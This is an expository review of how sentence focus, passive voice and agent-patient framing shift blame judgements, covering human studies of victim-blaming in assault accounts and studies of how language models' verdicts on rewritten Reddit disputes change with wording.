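# How Grammatical Subject and Agent-Patient Framing Affect Moral Judgements by Language Models

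## Grammatical subject, agent and patient

The grammatical subject of an English sentence is the noun phrase that the verb agrees with. In a sentence about harm, the subject can be the person who did the harm or the person who suffered it. Psychologists have asked for decades whether this choice affects readers' judgements. *When and Why We See Victims as Responsible* (Niemi and Young, 2016) found that people blamed a victim of sexual assault slightly more when she was the subject of most sentences in the account. The same question arises for language models, because people describe quarrels and grievances to chatbots such as ChatGPT and ask who was in the wrong. It also matters in content moderation, where *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) points out that misplaced blame can lead a platform to treat a victim as the offender.

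Suppose that Dan forces Lisa into a car. A writer could report it in any of these ways:

| Construction | Sentence | Subject | Agent | Patient | What drops out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Dan forced Lisa into the car. | Dan | Dan | Lisa | Nothing |
| Full passive | Lisa was forced into the car by Dan. | Lisa | Dan | Lisa | Nothing |
| Agentless passive | Lisa was forced into the car. | Lisa | Someone unnamed | Lisa | Who forced her |
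| No agent | Lisa ended up in the car. | Lisa | None | Lisa | That anyone forced her |
| Victim as agent | Lisa went with Dan in the car. | Lisa | Lisa | None | That Dan forced her |

The agent is the participant who performs the action in a sentence, whether or not they are its grammatical subject. The patient is the participant the action affects. Niemi, Hartshorne and colleagues (2020) use killing as a clear example. The patient is alive when the event begins and dead as a result of it, and on the linguistic account contributes nothing to the cause.

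An agentless passive such as "Lisa was forced into the car" still implies that somebody forced her, and in a longer story the previous sentence will often name that person. "Lisa ended up in the car" doesn't imply that anyone forced her, since she might have climbed in by mistake. "Lisa went with Dan" names both people and sounds complete, so its omission of the force is the easiest to miss. It makes Lisa the agent of "went" and Dan her companion.

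The best-known example of a sentence with no agent comes from *How much for a transitive?*, for which Fausey and Boroditsky wrote two accounts of a restaurant fire. In one, Mrs Smith "toppled the candle"; in the other, "the candle toppled". The accounts share all their nouns, verbs and adjectives, and in both Mrs Smith is reaching for her napkin, so a reader can work out that she knocked the candle over. Fausey and Boroditsky note that this contrast differs from the one between active and passive, since both sentences are active. "Force" can't be used without an agent, as "topple" can, so the sentence about Lisa needs a different verb and loses more of its meaning.

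### Two changes that look like one

Subjects and agents are easy to confuse because they so often coincide. *Moral structure falls out of general event structure* (Strickland, Fisher and Knobe, 2012) explains that something counts as an agent to the extent that it causes an event, intends it and starts it, and that the agent normally becomes the subject when a speaker names both an agent and a patient. The paper illustrates the strength of this pattern with an invented verb, "shmite". "The man shmit the dog" would mean that the dog bit the man, and no human language appears to have a verb that works this way. Speakers usually use the passive to make a patient the subject.

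The pattern has exceptions even among active verbs. *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) uses the pair "Gary scared Anna" and "Gary feared Anna". Gary is the subject of both, but in the second he has a feeling and Anna is its source. Strickland and colleagues use a different kind of pair, "John sold products to Susan" and "Susan bought products from John". Both sentences describe the same transaction, but the subject and the agent change from John to Susan.

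Two separate things can therefore vary when a writer rewords a description. One is sentence focus: which person is the subject of most of the sentences. (Linguists also use "focus" for the new or stressed information in a sentence, which is a different matter.) The other is agent-patient framing, which concerns whether the writer presents a person mainly as someone who acts or mainly as someone acted upon, by any choice of verbs and grammar. Four sentences about a trip to a studio show that either can change without the other:

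| | Dan is the agent | Lisa is the agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Dan is the subject** | Dan took Lisa to the studio. | Dan was accompanied to the studio by Lisa. |
| **Lisa is the subject** | Lisa was taken to the studio by Dan. | Lisa accompanied Dan to the studio. |

Moving down a column changes the grammatical subject while the agent and patient stay the same. Moving along a row keeps the subject and changes who the agent is, though "took" and "accompanied" may not describe quite the same facts. Moving from the top left to the bottom right changes both the subject and the roles.

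Niemi and Young's own materials include that diagonal change. In their newspaper article *Who Blames the Victim?*, Niemi and Young (2016) illustrated their rewording with "Lisa was forced by Dan" and "Dan forced Lisa", which differ only in sentence focus. The stories that participants read differed in other ways too. The perpetrator-focused story has "Dan takes her to his studio", while the victim-focused one has "Lisa accompanies him to his studio". The victim-focused story also uses a full passive (Lisa "is approached by Dan", where the other story has Dan approaching her) and an agentless passive ("She is continually asked"). Where the perpetrator-focused story has Dan "scaring her", the victim-focused one has Lisa starting "to get scared", with no agent named. Together the two stories contain all five constructions from the car example, so a difference in how people respond to them cannot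 be attributed to the grammatical subject alone.

The same confusion occurs in measurement. *The Impact of the #MeToo Movement on Language at Court* (2022) calls its indicator of victim-blaming the victim's "semantic role" in judicial opinions, but the indicator is the share of sentences in which the victim is the grammatical subject. It would count "The victim was followed by him" and "the victim followed him" the same way. In *Assessing Cognitive Linguistic Influences in the Assignment of Blame*, Zhou, Smith and Lee measure the two separately. They analyse more than 22,000 accounts of disputes that people had posted online, with one feature for the writer's use of the passive about themselves and another for whether the writer appears as agent or patient.

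"Agent" and "patient" have a different meaning in moral psychology, where the agent is the person who causes a wrong and the patient is the person who suffers it. Lisa is the victim, and so the moral patient, in every version of the car story, but she is the linguistic patient in only four.

### Cause, responsibility and blame

"Was it Lisa's fault?" combines several questions, which Yu and colleagues separate using distinctions from attribution theory, the branch of psychology that studies how people explain one another's conduct. Causal contribution is whether a person's action or inaction helped bring about the outcome. Responsibility is how far the person is accountable for it, given their control over events and any mitigating factors such as coercion or ignorance. Blame is whether the person deserves moral criticism after justifications and excuses are considered. Each judgement presupposes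 the one before it but does not guarantee the next.

A case from their test set shows the gaps. During an artillery exercise, a general orders a strike on one of two abandoned buildings and lets a platoon leader choose which. Workers are cleaning inside building A. The platoon leader and the soldier who carries out the order know this, but the general does not. The platoon leader picks A anyway, and the strike injures the workers.

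All three men contributed causally. The platoon leader has no obvious excuse, so he is both responsible and to blame. The general ordered the strike, and one could well hold him responsible, as the commander, for making sure that the buildings were empty, while blaming him little for a danger he did not know about. The soldier knew about the danger but acted under orders, and people will disagree about how much that excuses him. A signaller who passed on the order in a code he could not read would also have contributed causally, since the shells would not have landed without him, but he would bear no responsibility.

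Researchers draw the line between responsibility and blame in different places. Niemi and Young treat a judgement of responsibility as "nonmoral" and close to a judgement about cause, whereas Yu and colleagues include control and coercion in it. A model's rating of 3 out of 7 for "responsible" could therefore mean that Lisa's movements were part of the chain of events, or that she ought to answer for them. This ambiguity is a good reason to ask about responsibility and blame separately.

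The distinction also helps to show where wording might affect blame. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012), in *Moral, Cognitive, and Social*, base blame on the concepts of agent, intentionality and obligation, and their later Path Model of Blame divides the judgement into steps. Niemi and Young, in *Blaming the Victim in the Case of Rape*, trace these steps for both perpetrator and victim. An observer registers the event and asks whether the person caused it. If not, the observer assigns no blame. If so, the observer asks whether the person intended it. For an intended act, the observer weighs the person's reasons. For an unintended one, the observer asks whether the person had an obligation to prevent the outcome, and then whether they had the capacity to. For a victim, the path ought to stop at the question of cause. But an observer who grants her even a partial causal role continues, and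 may conclude that she should have foreseen the danger and could have avoided it, and therefore deserves some blame.

"Lisa went with Dan" gives such an observer something that Lisa did. It also omits the word "forced", which was the evidence that she had no free choice. Yu and colleagues list free choice among the factors that govern both responsibility and blame. The full passive, "Lisa was forced into the car by Dan", keeps "forced" and attributes no action to Lisa. If it raises her share of the blame at all, the cause has to be subtler, perhaps a reader's habit of expecting subjects to be agents.

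The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes blaming someone from judging them blameworthy. A criminal, for example, may see that his partner's scheme is wrong and still admire him for it. A language model's blame rating is a statement about blameworthiness, so we can ask whether the model rates Dan consistently without assuming that it resents him.

### Asking a model for a judgement

A researcher gives the model a prompt, made up of a description followed by a question, and records the answer. The form of the question determines what kinds of shift in the answer the researcher can detect.

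The simplest measure is a separate rating for each person. Niemi and Young asked participants to rate how responsible the victim was for what happened, and then how responsible the perpetrator was, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("very much"). Yu and colleagues have models choose between no, low, medium and high. Separate ratings allow both people to score high, or both low. A coarse scale can miss a small change in judgement.

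When people or models divide blame, the shares must add up to a fixed total. Niemi and Young asked for percentages that totalled 100 across the victim, the perpetrator and circumstances. Fausey and Boroditsky, in a study of a mishap on stage, offered "chance" alongside the two performers. Percentages can show small changes, but a change in one share forces a change in another. If Lisa's share falls from 12 per cent to 8 and there is no option such as "circumstances", Dan's share must rise by four points, whether or not the model judges him more harshly.

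A forced verdict allows only a fixed set of answers. The cases often come from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", where people describe a conflict and ask others to judge it. *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026) has models decide whether the person who posted the story is in the wrong. *Contextual StereoSet* (2026) also gives models fixed options, after descriptions in the active, the full passive, the agentless passive and the "get" passive ("Lisa got pushed"). Changes in verdict are easy to count and clearly matter to the person judged against. But a model can become much more inclined to blame someone without changing its verdict, and in a lopsided case the verdict will probably never change.

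Free-text answers are closest to how people use chatbots. Niemi and Young asked, "How could the outcome of this situation have been different?", and counted the answers that named something the victim or the perpetrator might have done. After reading a story about an assault at a party, one participant made three statements, all about the victim: the host need not have invited the man, need not have gone upstairs and could have fought back harder. The same method would work on a model's replies. It detects blame that no one asked for, but someone has to code the answers, and if the coder is another language model, the wording may sway it too.

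Two further choices apply to all of these. The first is whether to ask the model only for its answer or have it reason first. Yu and colleagues do both, and one variant requires the model to consider intention, free choice, foreknowledge, control and duty before it judges. The second is the grammatical subject of the question. Niemi and Young asked some participants whether the victim "was forced by" the perpetrator and others whether the perpetrator "did force" the victim. If a test rewords the story but always asks about Lisa first, or always asks in the passive, the question adds its own sentence focus to every trial.

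### The question

There are three views on whether a language model's judgements of Dan and Lisa should change when a text's wording changes but the facts it reports do not. The first is that they should stay the same, a property known as invariance. The second is that they should change where human readers' judgements change, and by about as much. The third is that the wording is evidence, because a writer who chooses "Lisa went with Dan" over "Dan forced Lisa" may be telling the reader something about what happened.

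## How human readers respond when the subject changes

Checking whether a model matches human readers requires data on how people respond. The closest data come from the third study in Niemi and Young's paper, which is the source of the Dan and Lisa stories.

Niemi and Young recruited 444 paid online workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk and kept 343 after dropping those who failed attention checks, did not finish or had taken part in a related study. Everyone read four short accounts of sexual assaults. Two involved a man and a woman, one involved two women and one two men. 169 participants read versions in which the victim was the grammatical subject of about three-quarters of the sentences, and the other 174 read versions in which the perpetrator was. Each participant read all four accounts in the same version, so nobody could compare the wordings.

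The questions came in a fixed order: responsibility first, then how the outcome could have been different, then the shares of blame, then how far the perpetrator had forced the victim. Putting the perpetrator in focus, instead of the victim, changed four of the answers:

| Measure | Average change | 95% interval | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of blame given to the victim | 3.3 percentage points lower | 0.39 to 6.12 | .24 |
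| Victim's responsibility, from 1 to 7 | 0.44 lower | 0.15 to 0.73 | .33 |
| Things the victim could have done differently | 0.21 fewer | 0.07 to 0.35 | .31 |
| How far the perpetrator forced the victim, from 1 to 7 | 0.72 higher | 0.46 to 0.99 | .58 |

The average changes are the midpoints of the intervals. The last column, d, is the gap between the two groups' averages in standard deviations. A d of .24 is small. In random pairs with one reader from each group, the reader of the victim-focused stories would give the victim more blame about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the wording made no difference. The interval for blame comes close to zero, so the true effect could be anywhere from negligible to six points.

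Readers of the perpetrator-focused stories blamed the victim less but did not blame the perpetrator measurably more. His responsibility rating hardly changed. Because the shares of blame add up to 100, the blame taken off the victim must have gone to him or to circumstances, but the rise in his share was too small to distinguish from chance. Readers judged the victim more harshly when the story focused on her, though Niemi and Young remark that one might have expected the attention to bring her sympathy. They suggest that people who want to reduce victim-blaming should write more about perpetrators.

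### Responsibility, blame and values

Niemi and Young also tested whether the wording changed blame directly or by changing judgements of responsibility. They used mediation analysis, which estimates how well the wording predicts blame, first on its own and then with the responsibility ratings held constant. With those ratings held constant, the wording no longer predicted blame, which is consistent with the wording changing responsibility and responsibility then changing blame. The data did not fit the reverse order, in which the wording changes blame and blame then changes responsibility. This agrees with the path model of blame, in which an observer decides what caused an event before considering what the person should have done.

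The mediation result is weaker evidence than the experiment. Niemi and Young randomly assigned the wording but not the responsibility ratings, so something else could have shifted responsibility and blame ratings in the same direction. All participants also rated responsibility before dividing the blame, so some may have tried to keep their answers consistent. The ratings of force and the lists of things the victim could have done also passed the test for mediation, so the analysis can't establish which of these three measures changed first.

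The wording mattered less than the reader's values. Before reading the stories, participants filled in a questionnaire measuring "individualizing" moral values, which concern care and fairness, and "binding" moral values, which concern loyalty to one's group, obedience to authority and purity. Participants who held binding values more strongly gave the victim more responsibility and blame, and politics, gender and religiosity did not account for the link.

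Values and these background traits together explained 14 per cent of the variation in ratings of the victim's responsibility, and the wording explained another 3 per cent. For the victim's share of the blame, the figures were 8 and 2 per cent. For judgements of force, the wording explained almost as much as values and background did (8 per cent compared with 9). For the number of things the victim could have done, values and background explained only 1 per cent and the wording 3 per cent.

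These percentages compare the whole range of values in the sample with a single rewording, which Niemi and Young designed to leave the events the same. A heavier rewording might well explain more. The percentages also come only from stories about sexual assault. Another of the paper's studies, which used a rape and a robbery, also linked binding values to the victim's responsibility, but it did not measure blame or vary the wording. No one appears to have directly replicated the focus manipulation.

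### Who forced whom

In an earlier series of experiments, Young and Phillips (2011, *The paradox of moral focus*) found that judgements of force depend on which person the reader has in mind. They told participants about a captain whose ship is about to sink in a storm. He orders a sailor to throw either the cargo or the passengers overboard, and the sailor obeys. They then asked some participants "Did the captain force the sailor to throw the passengers overboard?" and others "Was the sailor forced to throw the passengers overboard?"

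Participants agreed more that the captain forced the sailor than that the sailor was forced. If anything, agreement with the second statement should have been higher. It follows from the first, and because it doesn't mention the captain, pressure from the storm ought to count too. When the sailor threw cargo, the two statements got similar ratings.

A follow-up comes closer to a minimal pair. Participants read a story about a commander who orders his soldiers to torture captured rebels, then rated their agreement with either an active sentence ("The military commander forced his soldiers...") or a full passive ("The military soldiers were forced... by the unit commander"). Average agreement was 5.54 for the active sentence and 4.53 for the passive. The agent, patient and verb stay the same and only the grammatical subject changes. But all participants read the same story, so the subject changed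 only in the statement they judged.

Niemi and Young varied their question about force in almost the same way and found no difference. The two results may be compatible, because the gap in Young and Phillips's experiments depended on someone doing wrong, and Lisa, unlike the sailor, carries out no wrongful order. In a hospital version, a chief of surgery orders a doctor to prescribe a drug. When both knew that the drug would kill the patient, participants agreed more that the chief forced the doctor than that the doctor was forced. When the drug would save a patient whom the doctor disliked, the pattern reversed. When the chief did not know what the drug would do, participants rated his use of force about the same whether the patient lived or died.

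Young and Phillips explain this as motivated reasoning. People thinking about the sailor want to blame him for drowning the passengers, so they play down the pressure on him, while people thinking about the captain want to blame the captain, so they play up that pressure. Ratings of the storm fit this explanation. Participants rated the same storm 5.39 out of 7 for forcing the crew to throw cargo overboard but only 2.83 for forcing them to throw passengers overboard.

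Their last experiment varied the focus within the story, as Niemi and Young later did. All 53 participants included in the analysis answered the same active question about whether the captain forced the sailor. Those who read a captain-focused story averaged 5.11, and those who read a sailor-focused one averaged 3.96. The difference works out to a d of about .6, close to the effect on judgements of force in the stories about assault.

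The two stories differ in much more than grammar, although Young and Phillips describe their facts as identical. In both, the captain is the subject of the sentence that reports the order, but the stories describe different people's predicaments. In one version, the sailor's vessel is too heavy, the sailor will drown, and the sailor can save the ship only by throwing the passengers overboard. The other version gives these details about the captain instead. Readers of the sailor's version therefore learn that he had a strong reason of his own to throw the passengers overboard, and might sensibly conclude that he needed less forcing. Young and Phillips consider this explanation but reject it because a sailor on a sinking ship wants to survive in either version. That is true, but only the sailor's version makes this motive explicit.

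In a pilot, 83 people answered both questions about the captain and the sailor. The gap persisted on average, at 4.84 against 4.16, but 43 people, about half, gave the same rating twice. Another 29 showed the gap and 11 showed the opposite one. The identical ratings suggest that many people would not defend the difference if someone pointed it out.

### The passive voice

Several older experiments directly varied whether the reports people read were in the active or passive voice. In *Syntax, Semantics, and Sexual Violence*, Henley, Miller and Beazley (1995) had 54 college students read mock news reports of rape, battery, robbery and murder, then rate the harm to the victim and the perpetrator's responsibility. Men, but not women, rated both lower when reports of violence against women were in the passive voice.

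Other experiments had different results. *Writing about rape* (Bohner, 2001) reviews one by Lamb and Keon that found no difference between active and passive wording, and one by Bohner in which the effect depended on the reader. Readers who rejected rape myths (stereotyped beliefs that excuse rapists and blame their victims) held the attacker highly responsible whatever the wording. Readers who accepted the myths held him less responsible in the passive version than in the active one if the story contained details the myths could be applied to, and more responsible if it didn't.

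These experiments fit poorly with the victim-focus result. When judgements changed in these experiments, the change was in the perpetrator's responsibility, which stayed the same in Niemi and Young's data. Agentless passives such as "The woman was raped" may explain part of the difference, since a reader might well think less about a man whom the sentence leaves out.

The main study in Bohner's paper examines how people write about a rape, though Niemi and Young cite it as evidence that attention to victims makes people hold the victims more responsible. Sixty-seven German students watched one of two silent film clips of a rape. In one, two strangers follow a woman home at night. In the other, from the film *The Accused*, a woman has been dancing and apparently flirting with the rapist. The students then described the clip and rated how responsible each person was. They used the passive for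 25 per cent of the rapist's actions during the rape, compared with 9 per cent of the other actions in the scene.

Students who favoured the passive for the rape also tended to give the woman more responsibility, but the correlation was weak (.17 overall and .24 for the clip with the flirting) and not statistically significant in either case. The headlines that students made up for their reports showed a clearer relationship. Those who turned "rape" into a noun, or avoided the word, had rated the woman's responsibility at about 2.6 out of 7, compared with 1.3 for those who used it as a verb. Whether the verb was active or passive made no difference, though only 20 students used "rape" as a verb.

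The students saw the film before they wrote about it, so their view of the woman could have shaped their grammar. A more recent study of the same kind, *Does Linguistic Behavior Influence Blame and Punishment?*, showed people videos of someone causing damage on purpose, causing it by accident or just standing by. Viewers who thought the damage was intentional were more likely to describe it with a transitive verb, as in "she broke it", and people who used one wanted her to pay more. Zhou and colleagues found a similar link in their collection of online disputes. Posts in which readers condemned the author differed from the rest in how often the author used the passive to describe themselves, or appeared as agent or patient. But those posts describe different events, so the grammar may follow from what each author did.

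### Leaving out the agent

The effects are larger when the rewording leaves out the agent's part in the event. Fausey and Boroditsky gave the story of the restaurant fire to 236 students at Stanford University. Students who read that Mrs Smith "toppled the candle" rated her blame at 4.83 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.01 for those who read that "the candle toppled" (d = .53). The first group also wanted her to pay more towards the restaurant's $1,500 bill ($935 against $689).

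Fausey and Boroditsky then tested whether Mrs Smith was charged more only because people blamed her more. They told another 179 students how much blame a review panel had assigned to her, from 1 to 7 on a scale of 0 to 8. Students charged her more when the panel's figure was higher, but at a given figure they still charged her an average of $153 more after reading the version in which she toppled the candle.

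Their third study used an event that nearly everyone knew about. At the 2004 Super Bowl, Justin Timberlake pulled away part of Janet Jackson's costume on live television. In one account he "tore part of the bodice", and in the other "part of the bodice tore". The 589 participants gave him 39 per cent of the blame after the first account and 30 per cent after the second. The blame shifted to chance, whose share rose from 34 to 43 per cent, while Jackson's share did not reliably change. Some participants also watched the video, before or after reading, and the wording affected them just as much.

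This finding has the best replication record in this area, though the results are mixed. *Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame* (Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić, 2022) repeated the two restaurant studies. Both results held up in English with a large American sample. In Croatian, the wording had a smaller effect on blame and none on the amount Mrs Smith should pay, with or without the panel's verdict. *The role of linguistic agentivity in the attribution of blame* (Posavec) tested a wider range of accidents in Croatian and found an effect on blame for only some of them. *'he Ignited the Napkin' Versus 'the Napkin Ignited'* (Sudo, Durant and colleagues, 2019) found the effect in American undergraduates, and it did not depend on the race of the person who caused the accident.

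There is good evidence, in English, that readers blame people less for an accident when the description leaves out what they did. We can learn little from this about the effect of grammatical subject alone, because the edit that removes Mrs Smith as subject also removes her as agent. "The candle toppled" is also vaguer than "she toppled the candle", so a reader who blames her less may only be allowing for the possibility that the candle fell by itself. The video study makes this less likely to be the full explanation, at least for those who watched the clip.

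Calling someone a victim increases readers' support for them, whereas making them the grammatical subject seems to reduce it. In *Who's the "Real" Victim?*, Flusberg, van der Vord and colleagues (2022) gave people reports of a disputed sexual assault that described either the accuser as the victim of an assault or the accused as the victim of a false allegation. Readers tended to side with whichever person the report called a victim. Such a label states a conclusion that readers can notice and disagree with, but changing "Dan approaches Lisa" to "Lisa is approached by Dan" adds no new claim.

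### Why the subject might matter

One explanation is that readers think about what the person in focus could have done differently. In Young and Phillips's account, when the story follows the doctor, a reader imagines him refusing the order and forgets that the chief need not have given it. When the story follows the chief, the reader forgets the doctor's alternatives instead. The same would happen with Lisa, and a reader who can think of several ways she might have avoided the studio is more likely to think that she should have.

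Niemi and Young's data partly support this. Participants listed more things that the victim could have done when the wording focused on her. But the wording did not significantly change their ratings of how much a change in her actions could have altered the outcome. It also did not affect which of the two people they wanted to know more about. Focusing on the victim seems to have made participants think of more options for her without convincing them that those options would have worked.

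This account also explains the result about Lisa better than motivated reasoning does. A reader may want to deny that the sailor was forced, because he drowned people and someone should answer for it. Lisa harmed nobody, yet readers who focused on her thought that Dan had forced her less. Motivated reasoning could explain that only in readers who already disapproved of her. The two accounts also differ on which judgement comes first. Young and Phillips argue that people make a moral judgement first and that it influences their judgement of force, whereas Niemi and Young argue that people judge cause first and then assign blame.

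A simpler possibility is that readers treat grammatical subjects as agents by default. In an experiment by Strickland, Fisher, Keil and Knobe (2014), which Niemi and Young describe, people judged whether the subject of a sentence such as "X came upon Y" had acted intentionally. Coming upon someone is normally an accident, but people who had to answer quickly judged it more intentional than people who had time to think. If readers do the same with passives, "Lisa was approached by Dan" might leave a faint impression that Lisa intended the encounter. However, "X came upon Y" is in the active voice, so it can't show that readers treat the subjects of passives this way.

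Older evidence suggests that people give extra prominence to the subject of a passive sentence. Bohner recounts a 1968 experiment in which Philip Johnson-Laird asked people to draw sentences such as "Blue follows Red" and "Red is followed by Blue" by colouring a long strip. Most people gave more of the strip to whichever colour was the subject, and the difference was greater for passives. Bohner points out that prominence need not be bad for a victim, because a writer may also put her first out of sympathy. He suggests that the effect depends on what the reader already believes.

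### "Because he" or "because she"

The verb itself can also suggest who caused an event. Psychologists call this implicit causality, and they measure it by asking people to continue a sentence. Niemi, Hartshorne and colleagues (2020), in *Moral Values Reveal the Causality Implicit in Verb Meaning*, gave 459 people fragments such as "Bob coerced Amy because..." and asked whether the next word would be "he" or "she". Half the participants saw a man acting on a woman, and half saw a woman acting on a man. Choosing the pronoun for Amy means expecting the explanation to lie in something about her. How often people did so varied a great deal from verb to verb:

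| Verb | Chose the object, in per cent |
|---|---|
| congratulated | 89 |
| strangled | 54 |
| killed | 53 |
| forced | 39 |
| raped | 30 |
| robbed | 26 |
| impressed | 21 |

The figure for "congratulated" is high because people usually congratulate someone for something that person did. With "impressed", by contrast, the subject is the one who did something impressive. Verbs of harm and force averaged 39 per cent, so most people pointed to the person who did the harm, though for killing and strangling slightly more than half pointed to the victim.

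The choice shows where a reader expects to find the explanation, which may be a motive, a provocation or just a fact about the victim. It measures blame less directly than the responsibility ratings do, and the half who referred to the victim did not necessarily blame her for her own murder. For example, "Bob killed Amy because she had seen him steal the money" refers to Amy but makes Bob no less guilty.

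Even so, Niemi and colleagues found that people who held binding values more strongly, the values that had predicted blame, were more likely to choose the victim for verbs of harm and force. The result held in further samples of 249 and 788. People with stronger binding values also attributed more of the cause to victims when asked directly, but nobody had mentioned responsibility during the sentence task. Bohner had worried that direct questions might give people the idea that a victim was responsible, or lead them to hide that they thought so, and a choice between two pronouns largely avoids both problems.

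Implicit causality doesn't readily explain an effect of focus when the change is from "Dan forced Lisa" to "Lisa was forced by Dan", because both sentences use the same verb with the same two roles. All the sentences in this task were active, with the victim as the object, so the results don't show what happens when she becomes the subject. Implicit causality is a more plausible explanation where the verb changes, as it does from "takes" to "accompanies" in the stories about Dan and Lisa. Readers might look for the cause in Dan when he takes Lisa, and in Lisa when she accompanies him.

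### Moral typecasting

Moral typecasting, an influential theory that Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner proposed in 2009, seems to predict that focusing on a victim should protect her from blame. According to the theory, people tend to see others either as moral agents, who do good or bad things, or as moral patients, who have good or bad things done to them. The more someone looks like a patient, the less they look like an agent, and people blame only agents. A follow-up paper, *To escape blame, don't be a hero—Be a victim* (Gray and Wegner, 2011), found that people blamed a wrongdoer less if he had suffered in the past than if he had done something heroic.

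If so, a story that keeps telling us what happened to Lisa should fix her in our minds as a patient and reduce her share of the blame. Niemi and Young found that the victim-focused stories increased it. There are two ways to reconcile this. The simpler is that the studies ask different questions, since Gray and Wegner's participants were judging a victim for some other misdeed and Niemi and Young's were judging her for her own assault. The second draws on the difference between subjects and patients. Typecasting is about roles, and a person can become the subject of a sentence without changing role. The sentences about the trip to the studio show where the two ideas part company:

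| Sentence | Lisa's part in it | Lisa's blame, if subjects attract blame | Lisa's blame, if agents attract blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dan took Lisa to the studio. | Object and patient | Lower | Lower |
| Lisa was taken to the studio by Dan. | Subject and patient | Higher | Lower |
| Dan was accompanied to the studio by Lisa. | Agent but not subject | Lower | Higher |
| Lisa accompanied Dan to the studio. | Subject and agent | Higher | Higher |

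The predictions agree in the top and bottom rows and conflict in the two middle rows. Niemi and Young's perpetrator-focused story mostly uses sentences like the one in the top row. Their victim-focused story mixes full and agentless passives with active sentences in which Lisa does something. If the active sentences caused most of the increase in blame, then readers blamed Lisa more because the story made her more of an agent, as typecasting predicts. If the passives caused it, typecasting has trouble explaining the result. A stronger version of the theory would predict that passives lower her blame, because they emphasize what someone did to her.

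These experiments on people don't settle whether the choice of subject alone affects how much readers blame a victim. None of them measured blame of Lisa when "Dan took Lisa to the studio" was changed to "Lisa was taken to the studio by Dan" and everything else stayed the same. The experiment with the commander and his soldiers has the cleanest comparison of active with full passive, but its question was about force, and the soldiers were torturers as well as men under orders. The older experiments with news reports changed the voice but measured only the perpetrator's responsibility, not the victim's. Fausey and Boroditsky removed the agent altogether.

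Typecasting may also hold for some readers more than others. Niemi and colleagues point out that it suits people who think of wrongdoing as one person harming another. Someone who cares strongly about purity or obedience can see a wrong in an act with no obvious victim, or think the injured person broke a rule herself. For such a reader, having been harmed is a weaker defence against blame.

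## The view that a judgement should not change with wording

Whether Dan wronged Lisa is a question about Dan and Lisa. "Dan forced Lisa" and "Lisa was forced by Dan" describe the same act, so on this view they should get the same verdict.

The main argument is about fairness. Two women in different towns might suffer the same assault, and one writes that a man forced her into his car, while the other writes that she was forced into a car by a man. If a model blames the second woman more, it treats like cases differently, and nothing she did justifies the difference. The argument doesn't depend on there being one correct way to divide the blame. Reasonable judges may disagree about a hard case, but no single judge could give these two women a good reason for deciding their cases differently.

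People can also choose their wording, and the person who describes a dispute to a chatbot is usually one of the parties. If phrasing affects the verdict, fluent writers have an advantage over clumsy ones, and anyone can try several versions until one works. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, raise the worry that outcomes may depend on skill in presentation. Telling the story can already be a large advantage. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, tested a small Google model, Gemma-4 4B, on everyday requests for advice. In 45.3 per cent of cases, it sided with the narrator whichever party told the story.

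### A formal statement

Let J(x) be the judgement that a model gives after reading text x, with the question and instructions held fixed. Invariance requires that, for any two texts x and x′ that report the same facts,

J(x) = J(x′), up to sampling noise.

The qualification is needed because models usually generate answers partly at random, so the same text can get different verdicts on different runs. Each possible verdict v should therefore have the same probability for both texts, so that P(v | x) = P(v | x′). If the judgement is a rating from 1 to 7, the average ratings over many runs should also match.

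Researchers usually test whether wording affects a model's verdicts by comparing two rates. The flip rate is how often the verdict changes when they reword the text, and the noise floor is how often it changes when they resubmit the identical text. If wording has no effect, the flip rate should be no higher than the noise floor. But a model can pass this test even when wording does affect its verdicts. Suppose it blames Lisa in half of its runs on the original text and in every run on the reworded one. A run on the original and a run on the reworded text will give different verdicts half the time, and so will two runs on the original. The flip rate then equals the noise floor, even though the rewording has doubled how often the model blames Lisa. A test therefore also has to record the direction of the changes.

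The rule applies only to sentences that state the same facts. "Dan forced Lisa" and "Lisa was forced by Dan" seem to do so, though someone who treats a writer's choice of wording as evidence might disagree. It is less clear that "Dan took Lisa to the studio" and "Lisa accompanied Dan to the studio" state the same facts, so a model that judges Lisa differently after reading the second has not clearly broken the rule.

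### Reddit disputes in different tellings

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested whether language models judge a post the same way after it is rewritten. They used 2,939 posts from the first three months of 2025 on the forum "Am I the Asshole". Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each post in 11 ways. Four other models, since superseded, then blamed the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or gave no verdict. The researchers compared these 129,156 judgements of rewritten posts with each model's most common verdict over three runs on the original.

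The rewrites were of three kinds. Surface edits removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one, such as a remark about the weather. Point-of-view edits either kept the first person but dropped the forum's slang, ending with "Am I at fault?", or retold the story in the third person about "the main person". Persuasive edits added a line from the narrator, such as "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing".

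The persuasive additions flipped 10.8 per cent of verdicts, but they aren't a pure test of invariance because they add information. They could also backfire on the narrator. Most of the models blamed no one when a man had questioned his girlfriend's wish for caffeinated tea, which made her anxious. When his closing question was replaced with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four models switched from blaming no one to blaming him.

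The table gives the flip rates, in per cent, for the other two families and for three changes to how the researchers asked the question.

| Model | Noise floor | Surface edits | Point of view | Explanation before verdict | Instructions moved | No instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 21 | 39 | 47 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2 | 7.1 | 22.8 | 13 | 11 | 53 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4 | 8.2 | 27.0 | 27 | 19 | 51 |
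| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8 | 7.6 | 30.2 | 30 | 21 | 69 |
| All | 8.3 | 7.5 | 24.3 | 22.8 | 22.5 | 55.0 |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that surface edits changed verdicts little more than noise did. This may slightly understate the effect of the edits, because their noise floor counts a post as unstable if any of three runs differed, whereas the flip rate compares a single new verdict with the majority. A floor calculated the same way as the flip rate would be lower, probably between 3 and 6 per cent. The effect of point of view is well above either floor, and 37.9 per cent of the disputes kept their verdicts through the surface edits but flipped when the point of view changed.

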